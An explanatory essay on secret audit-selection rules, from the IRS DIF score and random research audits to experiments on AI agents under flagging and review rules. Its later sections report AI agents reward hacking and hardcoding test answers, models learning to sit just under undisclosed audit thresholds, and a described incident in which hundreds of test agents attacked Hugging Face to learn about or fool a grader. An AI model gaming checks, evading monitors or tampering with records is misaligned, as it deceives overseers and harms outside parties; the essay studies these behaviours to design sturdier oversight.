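Much of what is public about the score comes from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS. According to TIGTA's *Individual Returns With Large Business Losses and No Income* (2020), hundreds of the IRS's most experienced examiners used to sort through millions of returns by hand each year. They judged returns inconsistently, couldn't get through them all, and had less time for audits. In 1963 the IRS tried a computer system based on examiners' experience, but it selected more returns than the agency could audit.

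The DIF score relies on statistics instead. The IRS first audits a random sample of returns, which shows which of them understated their tax. Discriminant analysis, a method for telling two groups apart, then finds the combination of entries that best separates those returns from the accurate ones. In its textbook form, the score is a weighted sum of a return's features,

$$S=\sum_j w_j x_j,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0),$$

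where *μ*<sub>1</sub> and *μ*<sub>0</sub> are the average features of the two groups and Σ describes how the features vary within each group. A feature gets a large weight if the groups differ on it by a lot compared with the usual variation. As a made-up example, suppose deductions average 30% of income on returns that understate tax and 20% on accurate ones, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in both groups. If both follow bell curves, deductions of 40% are about 4.5 times as common in the first group as in the second.

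The IRS's formulas are secret, but TIGTA's *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019) describes them in general terms. The formulas use entries on the return, ratios between entries, and combinations of them. Each class of returns, defined by income or assets, has its own formula, so scores from different classes aren't comparable. A high score means an audit will probably change the tax owed by a significant amount. It doesn't show which entry is suspicious or account for how long the audit would take.

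Staff take the highest-scoring returns first, down to a cutoff for each region and class. In the process that TIGTA described in 2019, an experienced examiner, called a classifier, then read each return and decided whether it deserved an audit, which items to check first, and who should do the work. The classifier could accept a return as filed if there was an innocent reason for its high score. Local audit teams could also drop returns.

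DIF scores are also only one of the ways the IRS selects returns to audit. They accounted for 45% of the audits of individual returns that field staff in the agency's small-business division completed in fiscal years 2014 to 2018. The rest came from programs aimed at offshore accounts, dishonest tax preparers and other concerns. A taxpayer who isn't audited therefore can't tell whether the score was low, a classifier was lenient or the staff ran out of time.

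### Random audits

If the IRS updated the formula using only the returns that the formula had selected, it would never learn about evasion on low-scoring returns. To avoid this, it runs research audits under the National Research Program, which draws a random sample from all types of taxpayers. Examiners check nearly every line of each sampled return. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports roughly 13,500 to 15,500 of these audits a year between 2010 and 2014. They made up about 2% of audits for 2014.

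An article titled *National Research Program* notes that the previous program of random audits ended amid cost overruns and complaints of intrusiveness. By TIGTA's figures, random audits took up 22% of the time that the division's revenue agents spent auditing individual returns in fiscal year 2016, up from 8% two years earlier. Over fiscal years 2014 to 2018, the average random audit led to an assessment of $5,952, compared with $15,185 for an audit selected by DIF score. The IRS accepts the smaller assessments because the random sample is the only source of data for its DIF formulas.

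Random selection exposes evasion that the formula misses, but only if examiners detect it. The IRS uses a statistical adjustment to estimate what they miss. GAO reported in 2024 that this adjustment nearly doubles the estimate of tax lost to underreporting by individuals, from $145 billion to $278 billion, and that the IRS had not analysed the causes. If the adjustment is right, examiners find only about half of the missing tax, even in audits this thorough. The DIF formulas miss the same evasion, because returns with undetected evasion are recorded as accurate in the data used to build them.

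### What the law keeps secret

The legal protection for the DIF formula resulted from requests by Susan Long, who later co-directed TRAC, a group that collects government enforcement data. She and Philip Long used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, to ask for the data tapes from the IRS's research audits. In 1979 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the IRS had to release the tapes unless doing so risked identifying taxpayers. The Longs won a second case in the same court, over copies of the tapes at another agency, but the Supreme Court paused that release.

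In 1981 Congress amended section 6103(b)(2) of the tax code so that no federal law can require the IRS to disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure "will seriously impair assessment, collection, or enforcement". According to the Ninth Circuit's *Long v. U.S. I.R.S.* (1984), the legislative history makes clear that Congress was targeting the Longs' two cases. The court still sent the dispute back for a new hearing because the lower court had applied the wrong standard in reviewing the government's decision.

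The Ninth Circuit eventually let the IRS withhold the tapes it had used to develop DIF formulas, in *Long v. Internal Revenue Service* (1989). The lower court had found that even part of the data could give an educated reader enough insight into the formulas to risk serious harm. This is plausible, since anyone who had the same data and knew discriminant analysis could try to fit a similar formula.

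In *Wilder v. Commissioner* (1985), the taxpayer Kenny Wilder sued for several records the IRS had withheld, including parts of two documents that showed his own DIF score. The IRS argued that people could use such scores to work out the system, then file fraudulent returns that scored too low for an audit. A federal court in Alabama agreed, relying on the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for internal agency rules and practices rather than on the tax code. The Supreme Court narrowed that exemption in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), so section 6103(b)(2) of the tax code is now the safer basis for withholding the scores. In 2019 a lawyer in the IRS Chief Counsel's office advised by email that a DIF score counts as a selection standard under that section and that the agency would withhold it.

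Although one score reveals little about the scoring formula, someone with many scores could learn a great deal about it. If a score were a weighted sum of 50 features, 50 sufficiently different returns and their exact scores would be enough to calculate every weight. Learning the weights from audit decisions alone would take far longer. For the same reason, an operator that tells agents whether reviewers flagged their work should not tell them their suspicion scores.

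The IRS applies the ban strictly. Under its staff manual *Disclosure of Official Information* (2025), examiners who give taxpayers a copy of their file must remove the DIF score even if it is a zero or a blank. But a good deal of related information is available:

| Information | Status |
| --- | --- |
| DIF formulas and the data behind them | Withheld |
| DIF scores | Withheld |
| DIF reason codes | Available on request |
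| Statistical tables from the research audits | Released |
| Audit rates by income | Published |

IRS staff sometimes withhold too much. TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2020 Mandatory Review of Compliance* (2020) sampled 87 information requests and found six in which staff had correctly removed the DIF score but wrongly removed the reason code as well. The IRS agreed that releasing the codes would not help anyone evade the law. Long also kept her right to audit statistics. TRAC (2006) reports that a judge upheld a 1976 order requiring the IRS to supply them and gave the agency 14 days to comply.

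Taxpayers can therefore learn roughly how often the IRS audits people like them, but not which entries on a return raise the risk.

### What audit results can't show about secrecy

TIGTA has repeatedly criticized the DIF score as a way of finding unpaid tax. In 2019 it examined 3,430 returns that revenue agents had audited because of their scores. It split each of 11 classes into four score ranges, and the highest range produced the largest average assessment in only four classes. The IRS objected that the period was too short, the ranges were badly drawn and a few huge assessments distorted the averages. TIGTA repeated the analysis with more audits and 20 ranges of about equal size. This time the highest range produced the largest average assessment in two of the 11 classes, or in four after TIGTA limited the influence of extreme results.

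This is less damaging than it sounds. If the scores of audited returns contained no information, each of the 20 ranges would be equally likely to come first, and the chance of the highest range coming first in four or more of 11 classes would be less than 1 in 500. The IRS also picks DIF audits mostly from the top 2 to 3% of scores, so TIGTA was comparing high scores with slightly higher ones.

TIGTA's 2020 report suggests a more specific weakness. TIGTA looked at sole proprietors who reported no business income and losses of at least $100,000. The division's field audits for tax years 2013 to 2017 included 1,142 such returns, with an average assessment of $53,183, three and a half times the average for DIF audits. TIGTA identified another 33,176 similar returns that the IRS had not selected. But the 1,142 came from all of the division's audit programs, so they don't show how well DIF selection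 works on this group. The IRS also had some reason to audit those returns, so the unselected ones might have produced smaller assessments. The IRS refused TIGTA's request for a national trial.

Simple rules have sometimes outperformed the DIF score on a smaller scale. Between 2011 and 2016, three regional offices tried selecting sole proprietors by specific criteria. These audits found 11% to 55% more tax per hour than DIF audits, but slightly less per return in two of the regions.

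All of these figures measure targeting, or how well the IRS chooses among returns already filed, rather than deterrence, which happens before anyone files. If secrecy made everyone honest, audits would find nothing and the score would look useless. If the IRS published the formula and assessments then fell, the cause could be more honest returns or better-hidden evasion.

TIGTA cites IRS research from 1996, which estimated that the deterrent effect of audits in general was more than 11 times as large as the extra tax proposed in the audits themselves. If the estimate is right, it supports auditing more people, but the study did not compare secret criteria with public ones. No published study seems to compare the secret DIF formula with a disclosed one. Italy's disclosed thresholds are the nearest substitute, but the evidence from them doesn't include a period of secrecy.

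Still, taxpayers probably know less about the DIF formula than agents would know about a secret cutoff, because they see fewer results. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the IRS audited 0.5% of individual returns in 2016, down from 1% in 2010. At the 2016 rate, a tax preparer with 1,000 average clients would see about five audits a year, only some of which would result from DIF scores. Agents that pool their results could see more flags than that in an hour. A formula that might stay secret for years at the IRS might therefore last only a few days in a review queue.

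### Who the secret rules selected

Secrecy can also conceal mistakes and bias from the people they affect. Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although it doesn't collect data on race. They studied 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits.

The researchers had no data on taxpayers' race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. One weights each taxpayer by this probability, and the other measures how steeply the audit rate rises with it. Under conditions they checked against about 2.5 million North Carolina voter records, the first method understates the gap and the second overstates it, so the true figure lies between the two estimates.

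Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers with low or moderate incomes. Another secret system, the Dependent Database, selected about three-quarters of the audited returns in this group, so the DIF score was not the main cause. The database is used to find people who claim credits they don't qualify for, and it selects returns without review by a human classifier.

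Elzayn and colleagues then used nearly 72,000 random research audits to simulate other ways of choosing the same number of credit claimants.

| Basis for selection | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Selecting people by predicted overclaiming nearly reproduces the real audit rates, while selecting them by total unpaid tax reverses the gap between Black and other taxpayers. The people who owed the most had hidden so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and few of them were Black. Errors about which children a taxpayer could claim were more common on Black taxpayers' returns and are cheaper to check. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370,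 compared with $23 for other claimants, so if the IRS selected people by unpaid tax on a fixed budget, it would have to audit far fewer of them.

The team included researchers from the IRS and the Treasury, had access to confidential tax records, and learned details of the selection process that it could not publish, so this was not a case of outsiders reconstructing a secret rule from public results. Outsiders had noticed part of the pattern earlier, in a 2019 analysis of estimated county audit rates that Elzayn and colleagues cite. The ten most heavily audited counties were mostly Black, and the ten least audited were not. This gave reason to suspect a racial disparity, but the analysis couldn't separate race from income or show why the gap existed.

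Publishing the selection formula would not have been enough either, because race was not one of its inputs and government documents had already disclosed that the Dependent Database concentrated on credits. Connecting the rule to its results took individual tax records. The study could also help evaders, because it showed that credit claimants who hide business income are less likely to be audited than their unpaid tax would justify.

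### How outside inspectors check a secret rule

The study appeared in January 2023. In May, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. By September, the IRS (2023) had confirmed the study's general findings. It changed how the scoring system uses information about where children live, and announced that it would sharply reduce mail audits focused on the credit and similar benefits.

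The IRS was slower to follow through. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) found that the agency had introduced a new scoring model and was developing two alternatives, but had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. Part of the problem was that records used to confirm that a parent can claim a child lacked Social Security numbers for many fathers, more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white ones.

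These cases suggest that a secret rule can be checked without publishing it if inspectors see the rule and the individual records in confidence, then publish their findings. GAO has legal authority to examine tax returns when it audits the IRS, and TIGTA's reports have rows of asterisks in place of selection criteria. Such inspectors can find faults that outsiders could not see. According to FedScoop, GAO's *Tax Enforcement* found that some risk scores in the Dependent Database differed by sex and had not changed since 2001. If the system had been published, any reader could have noticed this much earlier.

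Inspection works only if somebody acts on the results. The IRS rejected both of TIGTA's recommendations in 2019 and two of the three in 2020, accepting only the one to keep better records on how it develops the DIF score. Few employees have access to those details, the main documents had not changed since 2014, and the agency had last tested the score against alternative methods about 13 years earlier. An operator with a secret flagging rule should arrange regular inspections in advance and require a public response to each finding, since agents and customers can't check the rule themselves.

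### AI in audit selection

According to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), the IRS's small-business division replaced manual classification of individual returns with a machine-learning model and was still piloting a second model to select returns. IRS managers said the change let them move 14 classifiers to audit work, which they estimated could add $26.1 million in assessments a year. The agency also used AI to help identify 75 of the largest US partnerships for closer examination in 2023.

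The classification model learns how entries on current returns usually relate to one another and flags returns that depart from the pattern. Unlike the DIF formula, it doesn't learn from past audits which departures turned out to be evasion. It can therefore detect a new scheme before any auditor has seen it, but it can also flag honest people with unusual finances and miss evaders who make their returns look ordinary. TIGTA urged the IRS to use audit results to improve its AI models, and found that the agency had no process for checking whether the models performed better than the methods they replaced.

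According to Nexairi's *What is the IRS using AI for in 2026?*, which summarizes a March 2026 GAO report, the IRS listed 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Of these, 77 were still in development. They cover much more than audits, although tax compliance and fraud detection form one of the largest groups.

GAO reported in 2024 that the IRS was also testing AI to select returns for the research audits it uses to check its other methods, but had not finished documenting how the models work. A sample chosen this way can still represent all taxpayers if every return has some chance of selection and the IRS knows that chance. If the AI never picks certain kinds of returns, the agency will stop learning about evasion on them.

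### Germany's required random checks

Section 88(5) of the German Fiscal Code lets tax offices use automated risk management systems to decide which cases need a closer look. They must not publish details of these systems if doing so could endanger equal and lawful taxation. The same provision requires the systems to select a sufficient number of cases at random for officials to examine in full. Officials must also examine the cases the systems flag, be able to pick others themselves, and regularly check whether the systems meet their goals.

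The US has most of these elements, but in separate laws. Section 6103(b)(2) lets the IRS withhold its criteria but doesn't require random audits. Elzayn and colleagues note that a law on improper payments effectively forces the agency to do some research audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit. The German provision is stronger on paper because it combines secrecy with random selection, though it doesn't define a "sufficient" number of randomly selected cases.

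The right number of random checks depends on their purpose. Suppose the operator of the review queue uses a secret cutoff for 180 of its 200 daily reviews and picks the other 20 at random from all 10,000 outcomes. This random review rate of 0.2% would deter only tricks that gain less than about 0.07 points, but it would work well for measuring how often agents farm outcomes. After 30 days, the operator would have 600 random reviews. If agents were farming 5% of outcomes and reviewers recognized all of it, the estimated farming rate would have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Reviewers could also find tricks in the random sample that the secret rule never flags.

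An operator that uses the lottery with 101 and 99 reviews doesn't need to set any reviews aside. Every outcome already has a known chance of review, so the operator can estimate total farming by counting each farmed suspicious outcome about 10 times and each farmed ordinary one about 91 times.

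## Tests of flagging rules and random review with AI agents

These estimates and the lottery's deterrent effect both depend on a draw that agents can't predict. An operator that already uses a language model to score outcomes might ask the same model to make the draw. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this with four models, and none ran a usable lottery without help.

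Much of the advice on reviewing AI agents, including Idowu and colleagues' recommendation of random audits, relies on analogies with human institutions. Tests on AI models are recent and cover only parts of the problem.

### A lottery run by a language model

Ezaki and colleagues gave the models invented customer requests, one at a time. The models had to approve each request or send it to human review, and their policy was to send about 1% to review at random, regardless of content. Most requests came with an identifier, a long string of digits and letters that can be read as a number.

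In the final test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol sent 17 of 1,008 requests to review, which is only a little high for a 1% lottery. But all 17 were among the 18 requests with identifiers in the lowest 1% of the possible range. A fair lottery would most likely have picked none of those 18.

In an earlier test with other requests, the same model picked nine out of 1,008 (0.89%), close to the target. Five of the nine had identifiers in the lowest 1%, and the other four had unusually low final digits in their identifiers. When Ezaki and colleagues checked both patterns on new requests, only the first recurred.

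The other three models rarely picked anything. The table compares the earlier test with one in which each request also included a random number between 0 and 1. Six of those 1,008 numbers were below 0.01, so those six requests required a review.

| Model | Picked without a random number | Picked with a random number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 7 |
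| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 10 |

A model that picks low identifiers could ruin the review lottery even if it reviewed exactly the right share of each kind of outcome. If it sent the 101 suspicious and 99 ordinary outcomes with the lowest identifiers to review, agents who could see their identifiers before starting work could farm the other 899 suspicious and 8,901 ordinary outcomes. They would gain about 7,160 points a day at no risk, compared with 6,800 under the published cutoff. Ezaki and colleagues warn of a similar danger when senders control their identifiers, although they did not test senders who adapt.

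Identifiers that begin with a date cause a different failure. In one common format, every identifier created between mid-2014 and about 2059 falls between 0.5% and 1% of the way through the range of possible values. A model that compares identifiers with the target rate would therefore review everything under a 1% policy and nothing under a 0.5% policy. GPT-6 Sol came close, picking 37 of 48 such requests at 1% and none at 0.5%. When the researchers wrote the same identifiers with hyphens, it picked none at either rate, so a trivial formatting change could prevent any review.

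### Moving the draw out of the model

Better instructions did not solve the problem. When Ezaki and colleagues told the models not to base their selection on the identifier or any other part of the request, all four stopped picking requests. Adding a second model may not help either. In a related task, GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time, compared with about 53% expected if they had chosen independently.

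Giving the models a random number worked much better. Each of the four models followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases and picked all six requests that it selected for review. But that is only 24 picks in total, and models that missed one review in ten would still have an 8% chance of getting all 24 right.

Ordinary code should make both the draw and the selection, because a model that only compares a number with 0.01 adds nothing but a chance of error. Ezaki and colleagues suggest this option but did not test it. Senders must not be able to influence or foresee the numbers, so the code can't calculate them from the identifier by a public formula. The result must also stay hidden until the agent has acted. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, show that random audits give a valid estimate of misconduct only if agents can't tell beforehand which cases will be audited.

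Repeating the selection can reveal a predictable draw, which counting reviews can't do. Two independent random draws of 1% from the same 1,008 requests would have about 0.1 picks in common on average. If several of the same requests are picked both times, something about those requests is driving the selection.

### What alternating between two rules would cost

No published test seems to measure how AI agents respond when an operator keeps changing its flagging rule. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) gives figures that can be used to work out the initial cost of changing the rule. The study used recordings of agents doing office work, some of it under pressure from simulated colleagues to do something unsafe. Of the 149 recordings in the final test, 81 showed harmful behaviour.

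A language model judged each recorded action benign, suspicious or malicious. The strict rule flagged a recording that received one malicious or three suspicious verdicts. A more lenient rule ignored suspicious verdicts. The researchers also tested a cheaper "gated" system, in which simple fixed rules chose which actions the model read and the strict rule applied to its verdicts.

The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 10,000 outcomes, 500 of them farmed. This assumes, purely for illustration, that the rules would detect farming as well as they detected harm.

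| Rule | Harmful runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Farmed outcomes flagged | Honest outcomes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 81.5% | 11.8% | about 410 | about 1,120 |
| Lenient | 61.7% | 7.4% | about 310 | about 700 |
| Alternating equally | 71.6% | 9.6% | about 360 | about 910 |
| Gated, with strict rule | 72.8% | 5.9% | about 360 | about 560 |

Before agents adapt, alternating equally between the strict and lenient rules catches 9.9 percentage points less harm than always using the strict rule, but reduces false alarms by 2.2 points. If detection is the priority, alternating is worthwhile only if adaptation would reduce detection by at least 9.9 points more under the strict rule than under alternation.

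That is unlikely with this pair. The lenient rule flags nothing that the strict rule misses, so an agent that receives no malicious verdict and at most two suspicious ones is never flagged by either rule. Alternating creates uncertainty only for agents with three or more suspicious verdicts, whom it lets through half the time. Two rules based on different evidence would work better, like the detectors for test-file edits and short running times in the earlier coin-toss example.

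The fixed gated rule does slightly better than alternating on both measures, but it caught only about one more harmful run and flagged two or three fewer safe ones, so the difference could be due to chance. The reduction in reading is clearer, since the model had to read an average of 2.33 actions per run instead of 8.15. An operator might therefore gain more by improving a fixed rule than by switching between two existing ones.

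The gated rule also had an unplanned component, because the auditing model sometimes refused to read a recording due to its content, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag. Fourteen of the rule's 59 correct detections depended on these refusals. In one case, the word "silently" in a request to take screenshots effectively served as a flag criterion, since the model stopped refusing after the researchers removed it.

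The recordings already existed, so the agents in them couldn't respond to any of these rules.

### Seven rules for a job board

The same limitation applies to a test on real job postings. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied RentAHuman.ai, a website where AI agents can hire people for tasks. They collected 303 postings in February 2026, about a third of which came through channels meant for software. Some of the jobs involved creating email accounts in bulk or standing in for someone else at job interviews.

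Two researchers labelled the abusive postings by hand. They then wrote seven fixed screening rules, which looked for features such as contact outside the website or many places at low pay. The rules flagged 52 postings, and only one was a false alarm.

This record is a best case because the researchers wrote the rules after studying the same postings. The paper's totals are also hard to reconcile, since it reports 51 correct flags but only about 35 postings across its six categories of abuse.

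The researchers applied the rules after the jobs had been posted, so the posters could not adapt to them. Mehta and Deshkumar expect posters could get around the rules by rewording requests, keeping messages on the website or splitting large jobs into smaller ones. Splitting would be especially useful because the rule against large numbers of low-paid places matched 35 postings, far more than any other rule.

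### Tests that coding agents can't see

Coding benchmarks often show agents some of the tests and withhold others. *SpecBench* (2026) has visible tests for the individual features of a program and hidden tests that combine them. For a database, the visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping data separately, while a hidden test may require all three at once. Some agents wrote features that didn't work together. Others stored the answers to the visible tests in a table instead of writing a working program.

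Failing a hidden test doesn't prove cheating, since an honest program can also contain mistakes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore shows agents up to three test cases per problem and counts a solution as reward hacking only if it passes those cases and further examination confirms cheating. An operator that compares visible and hidden results needs a similar follow-up examination, or it will punish honest agents for bugs.

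Hu and colleagues used their strict evaluator only to measure gaming. Failing it carried no penalty, so the models had no incentive to stop exploiting the loopholes in their ordinary tests. A secret flagging rule likewise needs consequences to deter farming.

An operator that keeps its flagging rule secret still has reason to state precisely what counts as good work, because agents may cheat more when the task is unclear. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested commercial coding agents and found far more reward hacking on nine ambiguous problems than on 145 clear ones. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models without instructing them to cheat. The models cheated 30.5% of the time on open-ended research tasks, compared with 2.9% on tasks that required a specific program. The tasks differed in other ways too, so these figures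 don't isolate the effect of unclear criteria.

These studies use hidden criteria to measure gaming. They don't compare the same agents on the same task with the criteria first published and then withheld.

### How rewards teach a rule that nobody disclosed

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. Language models reported which factors had influenced a result, and under some rules, how audits were allocated depended on the report itself. Such rules give a model an incentive to leave out factors that mattered. A simulated rational agent did leave them out, but a minimum level of auditing that didn't depend on the report made it truthful again.

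Real language models responded strongly when the incentives were explicit. They responded in the same direction, but more weakly, when they had to learn the incentives from feedback over several rounds. This weaker response became clearer in the two strongest models when the game lasted longer.

During training, a model can adapt to a rule without working out what it is. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Four use a trick with a suspicion score of 81, and four use a version of it that scores 79. The operator flags everything above 80, so reviewers catch the first four attempts, which end up with −36 points each, while the other four keep their 4 points each. The average is −16, so training makes the first version of the trick less likely and the second more likely. After many such tasks, the model's tricks will tend to score just under 80, although nobody has told the model the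 cutoff and it may be unable to say what the cutoff is.

A lottery with a single review rate doesn't favour 79 over 81, but agents trained under it are slow to learn that farming isn't worthwhile. At a review rate of 10.1%, a group of eight farmed attempts has a 43% chance of containing no reviews. At 1.1%, the chance is 92%. In a group with no reviews, farming appears to bring reward with no penalty, and only the average over many groups corrects this.

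In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested audits while training a small language model to write answers that an automatic scorer would rate highly. An audit replaced that score with one from a more reliable scorer, and the model was also fined points if the first score was too high by more than a set amount. In the random audits with fines, they raised the fine as audits became rarer, so that the audit rate times the fine stayed the same. The win rate is how often judges preferred the trained model's answers to its answers from before this training.

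| Audits | Size of fine | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% at random | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% at random | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% at random | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5% at random | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted, 5% at first | 20 | 73.1% |

Rare, heavy fines were barely better than no audits. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because a few heavily fined answers dominated each training update. Teodorescu and colleagues had likewise found that, for people, frequent enforcement matters more than severe punishment. An operator that raised the 36-point loss so that it could review less often would probably get poor results from AI agents as well as from people.

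The targeted audits checked any answer that the first scorer rated higher than a second scorer did by more than a fixed threshold. Nobody described this rule to the model, but during training 3.7% more answers than expected landed just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. Economists find the same kind of bunching in tax records.

The evidence is still weak, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points and the difference could be due to chance. The effect is also far smaller than the spike in the Italian tax files. The share of answers that triggered an audit rose from 5% to 8.2%, so the model didn't escape audits overall. The experiment used only one 1.7-billion-parameter model, and larger models or longer training might produce more bunching.

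Learning from penalties can also improve behaviour, as it did with the Italian thresholds. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to collude to keep prices high. When the researchers penalized programs that charged more than the market average, collusion fell sharply, and it approached zero as the penalty grew. A program could avoid the penalty by cutting its price, as the researchers wanted.

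### When agents know the penalty

Models also differ in how they respond when an operator tells them about enforcement. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested agents with four levels of enforcement and three ways of presenting the rule. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models, and benchmark scores didn't predict which models would comply.

Some models followed rules fairly consistently, while others weighed them against costs and deadlines. A stated penalty could lead the second kind to treat a prohibited action as acceptable if they took the penalty. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported this effect in people in 2000. Parents picked up their children late from day care more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness.

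Announcing review rates that are too low to deter farming may therefore encourage a model to farm when it would otherwise have obeyed the rule. An operator would have to test each model separately to find out how it responds.

### Believed and actual checks in the Hugging Face incident

Agents that don't know the real rule still act on what they believe about it. Graber (2026) uses this idea in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* to explain a July 2026 incident. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, about 1,200 AI agents gathered on an improvised message board, and 684 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

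To complete a task, an agent had to submit a secret code from the system it was supposed to break into. The agents had discovered how to generate these codes without breaking in, but the paper describing the test said that a grader would also check how each agent had obtained its code. Many agents attacked Hugging Face to find out about the grader or to get solutions that would look genuine. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how agents had obtained their codes, so attacking Hugging Face didn't improve the agents' scores.

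Graber models the decision as a mean-field game, in which many similar players respond to the group as a whole instead of to particular individuals. Let π be the probability an agent assigns to the grader checking. Let ψ be the rate at which an attacker expects to be able to alter its own record, *m* the extra incentive from what the group can achieve together, and η the rate at which it expects to be caught. An attack becomes worthwhile when

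$$\pi(\psi+m)>(1-\pi)\eta,$$

which means that π must exceed η/(η + ψ + *m*). The left side depends on π because altering the record helps only if the grader looks at it. The right side depends on 1 − π because an agent that is caught loses a good score only if the grader would have accepted its code anyway.

For example, if ψ and η are both 1 and *m* is 0, an attack is worthwhile for agents that think a check is more than 50% likely. If the record is harder to alter and ψ falls to 0.1, the threshold rises to 91%. If ψ stays at 1 but agents expect to be caught four times as fast, the threshold rises to 80%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the grader really checks.

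Here a stronger belief in checking makes misconduct more attractive. In the review lottery it deters farming, because an agent can always avoid the penalty by doing honest work. Many of the agents at OpenAI did not have that option. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents also thought that reading the board had already spoiled their records. Expecting a check therefore gave them a reason to tamper with the evidence.

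An operator that announces its review rates should therefore prevent agents from altering the records that reviewers use. It should also let agents report impossible tasks without losing points, so that honesty remains a better option than farming.

Graber compared several versions of the model with a published timeline of 1,206 agents. For 32 hours, about 22% of the agents on the board were attacking. The share then rose to 92% over about 13 hours, as a few agents found better methods and shared them. In one version of the model, agents had different beliefs about the grader and responded to the same discoveries, but didn't influence one another's decisions to attack. That version still reproduced five of the six features Graber looked for. The fit suggests that about a fifth of the agents were nearly certain there would be a check, while between a tenth and a fifth didn't expect one.

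Nobody measured these beliefs directly, and Graber entered the discovery times into the model instead of predicting them. The fit shows that differing beliefs could explain the attack, but doesn't prove that they did.

Graber prefers a record that agents can't alter. In the model, this prevents attacks by any agent that isn't completely certain of a check, as long as it sees some risk of being caught. Telling agents that nobody checks would also remove the motive, but it would make the test useless. A third option is to make detection more believable, for example with decoy passwords that alert the operator when used. Graber expects such threats to lose their effect unless agents sometimes see that detection is real. In the incident, OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert until about a week after activity on the board had died down.
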